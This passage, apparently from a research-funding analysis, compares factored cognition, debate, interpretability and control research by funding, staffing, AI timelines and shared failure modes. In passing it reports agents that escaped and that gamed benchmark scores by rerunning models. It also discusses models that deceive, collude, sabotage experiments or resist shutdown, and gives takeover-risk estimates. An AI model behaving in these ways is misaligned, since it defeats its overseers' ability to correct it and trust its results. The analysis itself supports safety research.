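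He concluded that GovAI reduces existential risk by about 0.081 percentage points. The figures give 0.162, but he seems to have halved this by multiplying by the original 50 per cent as well as by the five-point rise. When he replaced the single figures with ranges, the answer rose to 0.52, and he wasn't surprised that this was more than six times his first result.

These estimates are no more stable than the ratings, but they are much easier to correct. Anyone who reads the four figures can find the extra multiplication or argue that GovAI's effect is a tenth as large. Readers can't check a tractability rating of 3 this way, because it might reflect doubts about the method, the researchers, the budget or the deadline. If the specialists who rated amplification had instead estimated how often people can split a safety assessment into checkable parts, and how often the combined verdict would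 be right, a funder could see which estimate the specialists disagreed about and pay for an experiment on it.

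## Neglectedness: who funds each programme and how much

O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists what an extra $10 million would achieve in each research area, but didn't tell them how much money the area already had. A funder needs to know the existing budget because, under logarithmic returns, the next dollar does more good in a programme with a smaller one. Public funding records are most complete for factored cognition, since most of the known grants went to one organisation, Ought.

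### Ought's grants from 2018 to 2022

Open Philanthropy first gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018, then $1,000,000 in November 2019 to spend over two years. Two months later it gave another $1,593,333, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020). The three grants total $3,118,333.

Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the January 2020 grant at $1,333,333, about $260,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The two should match, because Good Ventures funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, but neither organisation explains the difference. Another donor may have paid it, or one of the two pages may be out of date. The gap is about 8 per cent of Open Philanthropy's total, too little to affect a comparison between programmes.

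Other funders together gave more than Open Philanthropy did. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reports three other sources of money up to July 2022:

- $5 million from the Future Fund
- nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds

These bring Ought's total funding to about $9.0 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave its support in two rounds, in late 2019 and the second half of 2021, according to sources cited in the page's edit history on the EA Forum (2020). The Long-Term Future Fund gave the $60,000 in rounds in November 2018 and August 2019.

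More than half of the $9.0 million came from Ought's largest known funder, the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed. Both the fund and FTX collapsed in November 2022. The EA Forum's total dates from before the collapse, so it doesn't show whether Ought kept all of the money.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons

In explaining the 2018 grant, Open Philanthropy said it considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected. It thought Ought's plan was flexible and that Stuhlmüller would notice problems and adjust. It also saw what it called minor indications that Ought was well run, such as a link with a Stanford professor and a place in a start-up accelerator. It expected few academic papers and would treat any as a bonus.

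Another reason was that the foundation trusted the judgement of Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, who was excited by the plan. Christiano also gave Ought his own grant, which makes his enthusiasm more credible, but he had helped to develop iterated amplification and was hardly a neutral judge of it. A later funder shouldn't count his support and Open Philanthropy's as two independent endorsements of factored cognition.

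Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, expected to lean strongly towards renewing it if Ought's research progress impressed Open Philanthropy and its advisers. Other measures of success mattered less to him. Dewey also investigated the 2019 grant, which suggests that he was satisfied, but the foundation published almost no reasons for making that grant.

For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before. It set the amount by combining the judgements of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a panel of advisers. The grant came only two months after one meant to last two years, so new experimental results are unlikely to have prompted it. Open Philanthropy has therefore published its reasons for first supporting factored cognition, but not what it learned from the work it funded.

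The EA Forum's figure for Open Philanthropy's funding of Ought, just over $3.1 million, matches the sum of these three grants, so the foundation seems to have given Ought nothing more in the next two and a half years. It may have lost interest, or Ought may not have needed the money once the Future Fund offered $5 million.

### Ought's turn to Elicit

By 2022 Ought was concentrating on its research assistant, Elicit. Most of Ought's staff later moved to a separate company, also called Elicit, which is a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated social purpose). Ought had argued that the assistant would make AI safer by helping AI governance and alignment researchers reason better, and by showing that developers can supervise how a system reaches an answer instead of judging only the result.

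Factored cognition can serve both aims, but neither required Ought to continue its experiments on whether people with little context can check a hard argument. A company with paying users also has other priorities. The $9.0 million is therefore an overestimate of what funders have spent on factored cognition as a safety method. If the Future Fund's money went mainly to Elicit, Ought had at most about $4.0 million for this research, and some of that probably paid for Elicit too.

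The judges for the deep test of factored cognition would cost about $1.5 million, at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. That would increase the $4.0 million spent on the programme so far by 38 per cent, or nearly half a doubling. Few grants of that size could increase the total for any other programme by as large a proportion. However, the calculation leaves out work that companies do under other names, which may be much larger.

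### Staff and money in each programme

The best public estimates of staffing come from two surveys. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work published up to November 2025, and its predecessor, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, also collected publicly announced funding. Both measure staffing in full-time equivalents.

| Programme | Staff, 2024 review | Staff, 2025 review | Announced funding, 2023–4 |
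|---|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition | No estimate | No entry | None listed |
| Debate | No estimate | No estimate | None listed |
| Interpretability: reverse-engineering | 100+ | 100–200 | "Millions" |
| Interpretability: sparse autoencoders | 10–50 | 50–100 | Possibly millions |
| Interpretability: applied tools | No separate entry | 30–60 | No separate entry |
| Control | 9 | 5–50 | $6,398,000 |

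These figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and did not collect funding figures in 2025. A commenter from AE Studio, an alignment company, also reported that the review had attached invented titles to the company's papers, and the review now lists the titles the commenter supplied. The ranges are also wide. The estimate for control research was nine people in 2024 and between five and 50 in 2025, so the field could have shrunk, stayed the same size or grown fivefold.

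Arb Research gives no staffing estimate for debate, but it lists Google and unspecified others as funders, and researchers from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Its separate entry on mathematical guarantees, which covers the institute's theoretical work on debate, lists five to ten staff. This is the closest figure to a staffing estimate for debate, though it excludes most of Google DeepMind's work and includes some research on other subjects.

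The number of papers and posts gives a cruder comparison. Arb Research lists six for debate, 22 for control, 33 for reverse-engineering and 44 for sparse autoencoders. A paper can take anything from a weekend to two years of a large team's time, but the gap between six and 44 is probably too wide to be an accident. Debate was almost certainly a smaller field than interpretability in the year the list covers.

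### Why announced grants mislead

Interpretability gets more funding than control, even though its announced grants add up to less. In the 2024 review, the named sums for five interpretability groups and projects total about $4.6 million, compared with $6.4 million for control. But interpretability had more than ten times as many staff, and AI companies pay many of them from unpublished internal budgets.

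Staff numbers give a better estimate. If control's nine researchers worked through both years, the announced funding comes to about $355,000 per person per year. At that rate, reverse-engineering costs between $36 million and $71 million a year, and control between $1.8 million and $18 million. The actual figure for reverse-engineering is probably higher, because company researchers tend to earn more and use more computing power.

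Reverse-engineering therefore has between two and 40 times as many staff as control. If the two programmes were equally valuable and tractable, the next dollar would do between two and 40 times as much good in control. On that assumption, the whole range favours control, but it is too wide to help much in setting the size of a grant.

Whether reverse-engineering has more staff than control depends on what counts as control. Arb Research lists monitoring a model's written reasoning separately, with 10 to 100 staff. Adding it gives control 15 to 150 people, so reverse-engineering could have anywhere from two-thirds as many staff as control to 13 times as many. A funder who credits control with the benefits of this monitoring has to count the monitoring researchers too.

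Interpretability's total is just as hard to estimate. Arb Research divides the field into 14 entries, whose estimates add up to between 384 and 934 people. But the same person can appear under several entries, so the true number could be much lower.

The companies publish even less about how they divide their own staff. Arb Research reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have separate teams for oversight, interpretability and control, but it doesn't give the teams' sizes. It estimates that safety staff make up less than 5 per cent of the workforce at each of the five large companies it compares.

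All these figures predate the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and strengthened its containment, so control is probably less neglected now than the table suggests.

The field is also growing, which makes old figures less useful. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical safety staff grows by 21 per cent a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. A programme whose staff stayed constant would lose half its share of the field in that time. The analysis puts scalable oversight in a miscellaneous category, so it can't show whether debate and factored cognition have kept pace.

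### Calls for proposals

Unlike past staffing, which shows who already has money, open calls show what funding researchers could apply for next. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the proposals were good enough. Applicants could ask for anything from credits for a commercial model to the starting budget of a new organisation.

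The call covers 21 research areas, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. An even split would give each area about $1.9 million, more than any single grant Ought received from Open Philanthropy. Granted AI's summary gives adversarial machine learning, model transparency (which is close to interpretability) and the psychology of language models as examples. It doesn't mention debate or task decomposition, but they could be among the other 18 areas.

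Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, ran a call for proposals in 2026, with a May deadline, that would have suited the experiments proposed for factored cognition and debate. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes two funding tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects lasting one to three years. At $50 an hour, judges would cost about $52,000 for the shallow test of factored cognition and about $62,500 for the debate test. Either would fit easily into the lower tier, and the deep test of factored cognition would fit into the upper one. According to its summary, the call covers research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier systems. Projects from all four programmes could fit that description, though it doesn't mention any of them by name.

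The UK AI Security Institute has the clearest public commitment to debate. Pfau (2025) explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the institute's alignment team divides a broad safety claim into smaller problems, including debate protocols and exploration hacking, that researchers can work on in parallel. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. Arb Research lists the project under control, so a funder who sorted grants by Arb's headings could credit control with money that went to debate. Sorting the project's grants correctly would mean reading the individual awards.

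One possible source of funding for tools like Elicit that split up hard judgements has closed. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning stopped taking applications in February 2026. Later that month, the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The request was about improving human decisions in general, so its closure is not a judgement on factored cognition.

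### Whether few funders mean a good opportunity

Factored cognition looks like the most neglected of the four programmes. However, others may have good reasons for avoiding it, in which case its low budget is also evidence that its chance of success is low.

As an invented example, suppose a funder gives each of two programmes a 50 per cent chance of being promising before looking at their budgets. Promising programmes attract plenty of money 80 per cent of the time, and unpromising ones only 20 per cent. If one programme turns out to have a tenth of the other's budget, its chance of being promising falls to 20 per cent and the other's rises to 80 per cent. The next dollar given to the neglected programme then does 2.5 times as much good as one given to the other, instead of ten times as much.

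The neglected programme can also lose its advantage. If other funders are so perceptive that 98 per cent of promising programmes attract plenty of money, the neglected programme has only about a 2 per cent chance of being promising, and its next dollar does less than a third as much good as the other programme's. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how good the judgement of the funders who stayed away is.

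At least one of those funders, Coefficient Giving, looks at some areas closely. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which participants in MATS, a training programme, work under mentors from the foundation. They interview outside experts to help assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects the foundation might actively seek out. If Coefficient Giving has examined task decomposition this way and turned it down, its reasons deserve a lot of weight, but the lack of grants is much weaker evidence if it has never looked. Another funder could ask which is the case.

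The number of funders can also be a poor guide to how much money a programme receives. Debate has few visible outside funders, but Google alone could be paying for a large programme.

### Why factored cognition may have so few researchers

People may have tried factored cognition and found that it didn't work well enough. Ought's move to Elicit fits this explanation, as do its inconclusive results on whether two-level arguments work better than one-level ones. But Ought's funders showed no sign of losing confidence. Open Philanthropy's three grants increased in size each time, and the Future Fund made its grant after several years of experiments. Ought may have changed direction because better language models made a useful product possible, in which case the change is little evidence about whether its original idea could work.

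Companies may also be doing factored cognition research under another name. The 2024 review discusses OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, under the heading "The revenge of factored cognition?" The comparison is loose, because such models write their reasoning in one continuous context. The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues are a better example, since they send pieces of a task to separate copies of the model. Arb Research lists an essay by Stuhlmüller on reasoning-based alternatives to reinforcement learning under brain-like AI, where a reader looking for factored cognition would not expect it.

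Most of this company work concerns capability, so a funder should estimate neglectedness separately for capability and safety research.

If a programme is short of researchers, a funder would do better to pay for training and wait several years for the results. If hardly anyone knows how to run experiments with hundreds of human judges, for example, a large grant may only raise the salaries of the few who do. Debate's theoretical work could have the same problem, because it needs people who know both complexity theory and machine learning.

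A field can also shrink for reasons unrelated to its promise. Ought lost its largest funder when FTX collapsed. The 2024 review lists an OpenAI team of 10 to 50 people who planned to use recursive reward modelling, among other methods. A year later, Arb Research found no named successor to that team. A reorganisation or a bankruptcy is much weaker evidence against a method than a failed experiment, and it may leave trained researchers whom a new funder could hire.

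### Evidence that would separate these explanations

The cheapest first step for a funder would be to interview Ought's former staff. The funder could ask what result would have persuaded them to continue the experiments with human judges, and whether they would resume them if someone paid for it. If several of them independently described the same technical obstacle, that would be good evidence that they had tried the method and found it inadequate. If they mostly talked about the appeal of Elicit, the method would still be largely untested.

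To find out how much companies already do, the funder could sort recent papers by what they measure rather than by the name of the method. If a few dozen papers measured how many errors an overseer with limited context catches, the programme would be less neglected than it appears.

A funder could test whether researchers are available by issuing a small call for proposals that names both debate and task decomposition. Applicants should have to list earlier applications for the same project and the reasons other funders gave for rejecting them. Strong proposals that had failed only because a funder ran out of money would be the best sign of neglect. If several funders had rejected similar proposals because of the same flaw in the method, the low budget would probably be justified. If hardly anyone applied, the funder could offer a year's salary to researchers willing to move from a related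 field, then see whether more people applied to the next call.

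## How the comparison depends on AI timelines

A funder who pays to train new researchers in debate or task decomposition may wait five years for their best work. Whether that is too long depends on timelines, estimates of when AI systems will reach a specified level of capability. The comparison involves three separate questions: when a programme's results will arrive, when developers will need them, and at what level of AI capability the method will stop working. The usual advice, to fund quick research if advanced AI is near and slow research if it isn't, mixes these questions up.

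The answers differ between programmes, and within interpretability they differ so much that it needs two rows:

| Programme | When results could arrive | When developers need them | What would stop the method working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Now, with steady improvements | Now, since agents have already escaped | Systems that can outwit their monitors |
| Applied interpretability | Within months | Now, since models recognise tests | Dangers that no labelled example resembles |
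| Full reverse-engineering | 2030 to 2035 on Amodei's estimate, if ever | Before they rely on models they can't test | Concepts that people can't understand |
| Debate | First tests in weeks, a proven training method probably in years | When AI does important work that people can't check | Too wide a gap between debater and judge |
| Factored cognition | Shallow test in weeks, deep test in two to four years | When AI does important work that people can't check | Conclusions that don't split into small steps |

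Most of these entries are judgements, but they show that the comparison depends on more than how soon each approach could be ready. Control is available early, though its proponents don't expect it to be enough against systems far beyond human ability. Factored cognition might work on more capable systems, because people would still be checking small steps, but the evidence for it may come too late. The shallow tests of factored cognition and debate would each take only about two months, so short timelines give little reason not to fund them.

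### A break-even example

Suppose a funder has one grant to make. Quick research would yield 2 units of risk reduction no matter when advanced AI arrives. Slow research would yield 5 units, but only if AI arrives late enough for developers to use the results. If p is the chance of early arrival, slow research would yield 5 × (1 − p) units on average. The two options are equal when p is 60 per cent, and quick research is better when p is higher.

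"Early" here means before the slow research is ready. If the deep test of factored cognition began now and took four years, and developers then needed another year to adopt the method, early would mean before late 2031. With twice as many judges, the test would take two years, and early would mean before late 2029. Hiring them could therefore make the slow grant the better choice even if the forecasts didn't change.

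Quick research may also be worth less if AI arrives late, because companies would have had time to do it themselves. If quick research yields 2 units when AI arrives early and 1 when it arrives late, the quick grant is better only when p is above 67 per cent.

The value of p matters less when dividing a whole field's money than when choosing between two grants. With logarithmic returns, the best split is proportional to the expected values. If p is 50 per cent, the expected value is 2 for quick research and 2.5 for the alternative, so quick research should get 44 per cent of the money. If p is 70 per cent, it should get 57 per cent.

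### Two sets of forecasts

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, down from late 2029 three months earlier, and Lifland's was mid-2030, down from early 2032.

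A later update from the AI Futures Project moved the forecasts slightly earlier and added new methods. One new method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed. That takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in 2028. If AI made programmers only 4 per cent faster today, roughly his lower bound, reaching the same level at the same growth rate would take a little under four years. The doubling time is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

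Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on that update, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. The group's model gave higher figures, which he thought were too confident.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026, reports much later dates from experts. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Combining the 80 and 25 per cent figures implies roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, gave a median of 2047.

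The two groups forecast different events. An automated coder only has to replace the programmers at an AI company. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to be on sale, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The AI Futures Project also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2029 and the panel's AGI in 2045 without contradiction. Ryan Greenblatt forecast a third event, the full automation of AI research and development, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He put the chance of that by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, almost twice his earlier estimate.

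The panel may be underestimating near-term progress. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. While the survey was open, a new model reached 3.1 hours, so most of the rise expected by December had already happened by early May. This is some reason to take early dates for automated coding seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will outperform lawyers and managers.

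For a method ready in late 2031, linear interpolation between Halstead's two dates gives about a 67 per cent chance of early arrival. The panel's figures put it below 20 per cent. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 60 per cent threshold, so the funder has to decide which event creates the need for the method. Developers will need a way to check AI-written research once AI does most of the research, which will probably happen close to the arrival of an automated coder. They won't need a way to oversee systems that surpass experts in every field until something more like AGI arrives.

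The funder should also allow for a slowdown. If there is a 25 per cent chance that regulation or company pauses would push an early arrival past 2031, Halstead's 67 per cent falls to about 50, and the slow grant is better again. The disagreement between Halstead and the panel matters less when funding a whole field. Quick research would get about 55 per cent of the money on Halstead's figures and at most a third on the panel's.

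### Plans for short timelines

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asked what an AI company should do if it expected to have AI able to replace its top researchers by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. Hobbhahn, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, assumed that interpretability and scalable oversight would improve without a major breakthrough. His plan has two layers. The first contains what he thinks any plan must include, such as detailed monitoring, control, security and a better understanding of scheming. The second contains work he considers important but less urgent, including debate.

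Interpretability appears in both layers. Hobbhahn puts simple probes in the first because a company could run thousands of them at almost no extra cost. He leaves fundamental research for the second because working out the fundamentals first would be too risky if only two or three years remain.

This ranking depends heavily on Hobbhahn's assumption that there will be no breakthrough in scalable oversight, which naturally leads him to rely on something else. His plan also creates a need for oversight, because he hopes that the first very capable AI will compress 100 years of safety research into less than one, and somebody will have to judge the results. He wants some work on debate to continue. He suggests, among other things, trying existing methods on tasks that closely resemble their eventual use, for example by running debates in settings that test whether a model can sabotage its developer.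 Short timelines might therefore change which debate project a funder supports as well as how much money debate receives.

For Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the time available depends on political will. He describes five plans:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years.
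- **Plan C:** a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. He thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which favour control and applied interpretability. Under Plan A, researchers could finish the deep test of factored cognition and repeat it before anyone needed the answer. Under Plan C, even the eight-week debate experiment could use up a company's whole lead, so the company would have to choose from methods already tested. The small team in Plan D could use only methods with a low safety tax, such as probes and inexpensive monitors.

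### Where a funder's money changes more

A grant sometimes achieves most in a scenario other than the most likely one. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start work at once may reduce the risk of a takeover most by preparing for 2027. Funders probably achieve more by preparing for 2035. If automation comes by 2027, there is little time to train researchers or start organisations, so skilled people would be scarcer than money. A funder with more time can build new teams, and may later be able to hire AI researchers. Because of its two-year limit, the survey of specialists left out most of these opportunities.

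There are good reasons to fund work that prepares for a very early arrival. Fewer people are doing it, the risk of takeover is probably higher if AI arrives that soon, and a funder can turn money into work quickly when trained control researchers are waiting for salaries. But Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the middle scenario than in the early one, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. If each unit of risk reduction counts 1.4 times as much when AI arrives late, the break-even point in the example rises from 60 to 68 per cent. At Halstead's 67 per cent, the two grants would then be almost equally valuable.

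Forethought's estimates suggest that the best slow projects are those that could produce results by about 2035. It values the 2045 scenario less than the 2027 one, mainly because it expects China and other authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. Forethought calls the analysis rough, and another funder may reject its political judgement.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

These speed estimates mostly assume that people do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of it. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

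Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score on three to five public benchmarks. It then read the other agents' results and tried again. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

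For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours each and proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Leaving out the cost of the chips, five agents beat the best human idea for about $130, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

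Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts and was probably partly due to luck. The check on the models' general abilities was also weak, since it could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Cheating was a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same model to get a better score, and none of the winning methods came from it. However, these agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

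In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. Audit scores are an imperfect measure of success, since Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits once failed to reveal severe misalignment.

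The choice of problems is the most important limit for the comparison of the four programmes. Chen and colleagues selected faults that public benchmarks can measure and left out scalable oversight, which they considered too hard to supervise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) did address one scalable oversight problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers on this problem too.

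### Whether cheap AI labour rescues slow research

AI agents speed up a research programme only if a shortage of researchers is slowing it down. A project that needs five years of work would take 1.4 years if agents could do four-fifths of it ten times as fast, but 2.75 years if they could do only half of it that fast.

Interpretability and control could benefit most, because many of their experiments run without human judges. The agents could also help with the mathematics of debate, since computers can check formal proofs. But a valid proof can start from a faulty definition, as the 2026 correction to the theorem on prover-estimator debate shows. Unless AI judges could reliably replace human ones, the deep test of factored cognition would benefit least, because human judgements would take up most of its four years.

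The break-even point in the example would change if AI agents could continue unfinished slow research and recover even part of its value. If they could get 1 unit of value from it after an early arrival, the quick grant would be better only when p is above 75 per cent. Hobbhahn tentatively suggests preparing for this by writing 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out later.

The same prospect is a reason to delay some grants. If research costs $4 an hour instead of $150, a given sum buys about 37 times as many hours. A funder could postpone work that agents will soon do equally well, and pay now for what those agents will need, such as models with planted faults and hard questions with expert answers. Waiting is risky, because AI capabilities may improve faster than automated research can make AI safer. Chen and colleagues note that some serious faults may appear only when agents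 work for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs to observe and correct them.

### Checking what the agents produce

Automated research may also make factored cognition and debate more valuable, because someone has to check its results. A full 48-hour run of five agents costs $960 at Anthropic's rate and can produce about 150 methods. If a researcher took half an hour to check each one, this would take 75 hours and cost $11,250. Halving the checking time would save $5,625, nearly six times the cost of the agents.

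In the August study, the best methods were chosen by benchmark score, so nobody had to read every method. Most arguments about whether a new system is scheming have no such score. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about convincing but wrong safety assessments applies to this kind of work, and debate and factored cognition can be used on it.

But automated research also means developers will need these methods sooner. They may have to rely on rough versions, such as the single critique that gave almost all of debate's benefit in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Automated research also makes control more valuable, since an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company has many chances to sabotage them. A funder who expects AI to take over research soon therefore has a stronger reason to fund control and quick tests of simple oversight methods than to fund a four-year study of deep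 arguments.

A funder could also make oversight research easier to automate by paying experts to write research reports with planted errors and known verdicts. Agents could then test ways of splitting a report into parts, or rules for a debate, and be scored on how often a weaker judge reached the right verdict. One set of reports would not be enough, because when Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests. The funder would need several sets, written by different experts in different fields, and would have to keep at least one hidden from the agents.

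## Whether the programmes would fail for the same reasons

Funding several programmes partly insures against the failure of any one. If debate fails to expose a dishonest system, control may still keep that system from doing serious damage. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. It works less well when the same conditions defeat several safeguards, so the value of a grant depends partly on which other safeguards developers will have.

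### How correlation changes marginal value

Suppose developers have one safeguard that fails 10 per cent of the time, and a catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. Adding another that also fails 10 per cent of the time cuts the risk to 1 per cent if the two fail independently. In general, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and r is the correlation between the failures. If r is 0.5, the risk is 5.5 per cent. An independent safeguard that fails 20 per cent of the time would be a better addition, because it would bring the risk down to 2 per cent. It stays the better choice as long as the correlation between the two more reliable safeguards is above about 0.11.

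Correlation also affects which research is worth funding. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if a shared cause disabled both safeguards 5.3 per cent of the time, and each failed independently in 5 per cent of the remaining cases. A grant that halved one safeguard's independent failures would then lower the chance that both fail by about 0.12 percentage points, while one that halved the likelihood of the shared cause would lower it by 2.6 points, about 22 times as much.

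### Dung and Mai's seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether alignment methods would fail for the same reasons. They judged seven methods against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Iterated amplification, debate and representation engineering are the methods closest to the programmes compared here. Representation engineering finds the direction in a model's activations that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens it. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

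| Failure mode | Amplification | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the safety tax | Yes | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | No | Yes | No |
| Models become deceptive early in training | Table: no. Text: possibly | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | Table: no. Text: possibly | Yes | No |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Yes | No |
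| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | No | Yes | No |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Emergent misalignment means that training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

Dung and Mai are unsure about debate's safety tax. Long exchanges before a human judge are expensive, but a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts might take the human's place in most of them. They expect debate to break down at some level of capability, since gorillas could not judge a debate between people. They don't count early deception against debate, because there are theorems in which honest strategies win. That is generous, because the theorems assume debaters who play well, and a deceptive model might hold back winning arguments during training.

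Representation engineering is cheap, and Dung and Mai think it will probably work however capable the system is, because it acts on the parts of a network that drive a behaviour. But developers apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that is already deceptive may be able to evade it. Training with it could also teach a model to deceive more skilfully.

Amplification has a high safety tax because a person has to split every task, and some tasks may become too complex for anyone to split. But the person's role also limits which skills the model learns, so Dung and Mai do not expect a jump in capabilities to make the method fail.

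They conclude that relying only on the methods developers find easiest to add, such as training on human or AI feedback, is very risky because these methods share almost all their failure modes. They think a method with unusual failure modes often deserves priority over one that fails less often but tends to fail when the others do. They think debate and representation engineering together would avoid almost every failure mode on the list, so they recommend much more research on fitting debate into the usual way of training models, with representation engineering as an extra layer if debate helps. They also consider amplification promising in theory, but suspect that researchers may have to redesign it to bring down its cost, and that publicly funded projects are more likely than companies to pay for it.

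Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a different kind of training. Research on factored cognition could have some value for this reason, even if no developer would use the method today.

The case for combining debate with representation engineering depends heavily on the table's entry for debate, which is doubtful. The table lists dangerous generalisation as the only failure mode the two methods share. If early deception can also defeat debate, they share both of representation engineering's failure modes, and a developer could not rely on either method against a model that learned to deceive early.

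### What amplification shares with the other methods

Dung and Mai are inconsistent about amplification. In their table, they don't count deception and collusion among its failure modes, but in the text they write that AI systems trained this way may deceive people and that systems working on different subtasks may collude. In their discussion, they again name debate and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals, as the only methods that early deception may not threaten. The text is more convincing than the table, because a model trained by amplification could still become more capable than people, and nothing in the method stops it from deceiving them.

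The entry for emergent misalignment is also doubtful. Dung and Mai trace this problem to pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and say that amplification teaches a model its skills without pretraining. That fits the version Christiano and colleagues described in 2018, in which the model begins by answering at random, but the later experiments on splitting tasks among language models all started with pretrained models. Dung and Mai assume that debate would probably include pretraining, and there is no obvious reason to treat amplification differently.

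They also say that the difficulty of evaluation is irrelevant to amplification. This may be true when a developer uses it to train a model, but factored cognition can also be a way of checking work. The people checking the dam report need to find their small checks easier than designing the software. The overlap therefore depends on which of these corrections a funder accepts:

| Version of amplification | Failure modes | Shared with debate | Shared with representation engineering |
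|---|---|---|---|
| As in Dung and Mai's table | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| As in their text | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| As in their text, with a pretrained model | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The same, used to check work | 6 | 4 | 2 |

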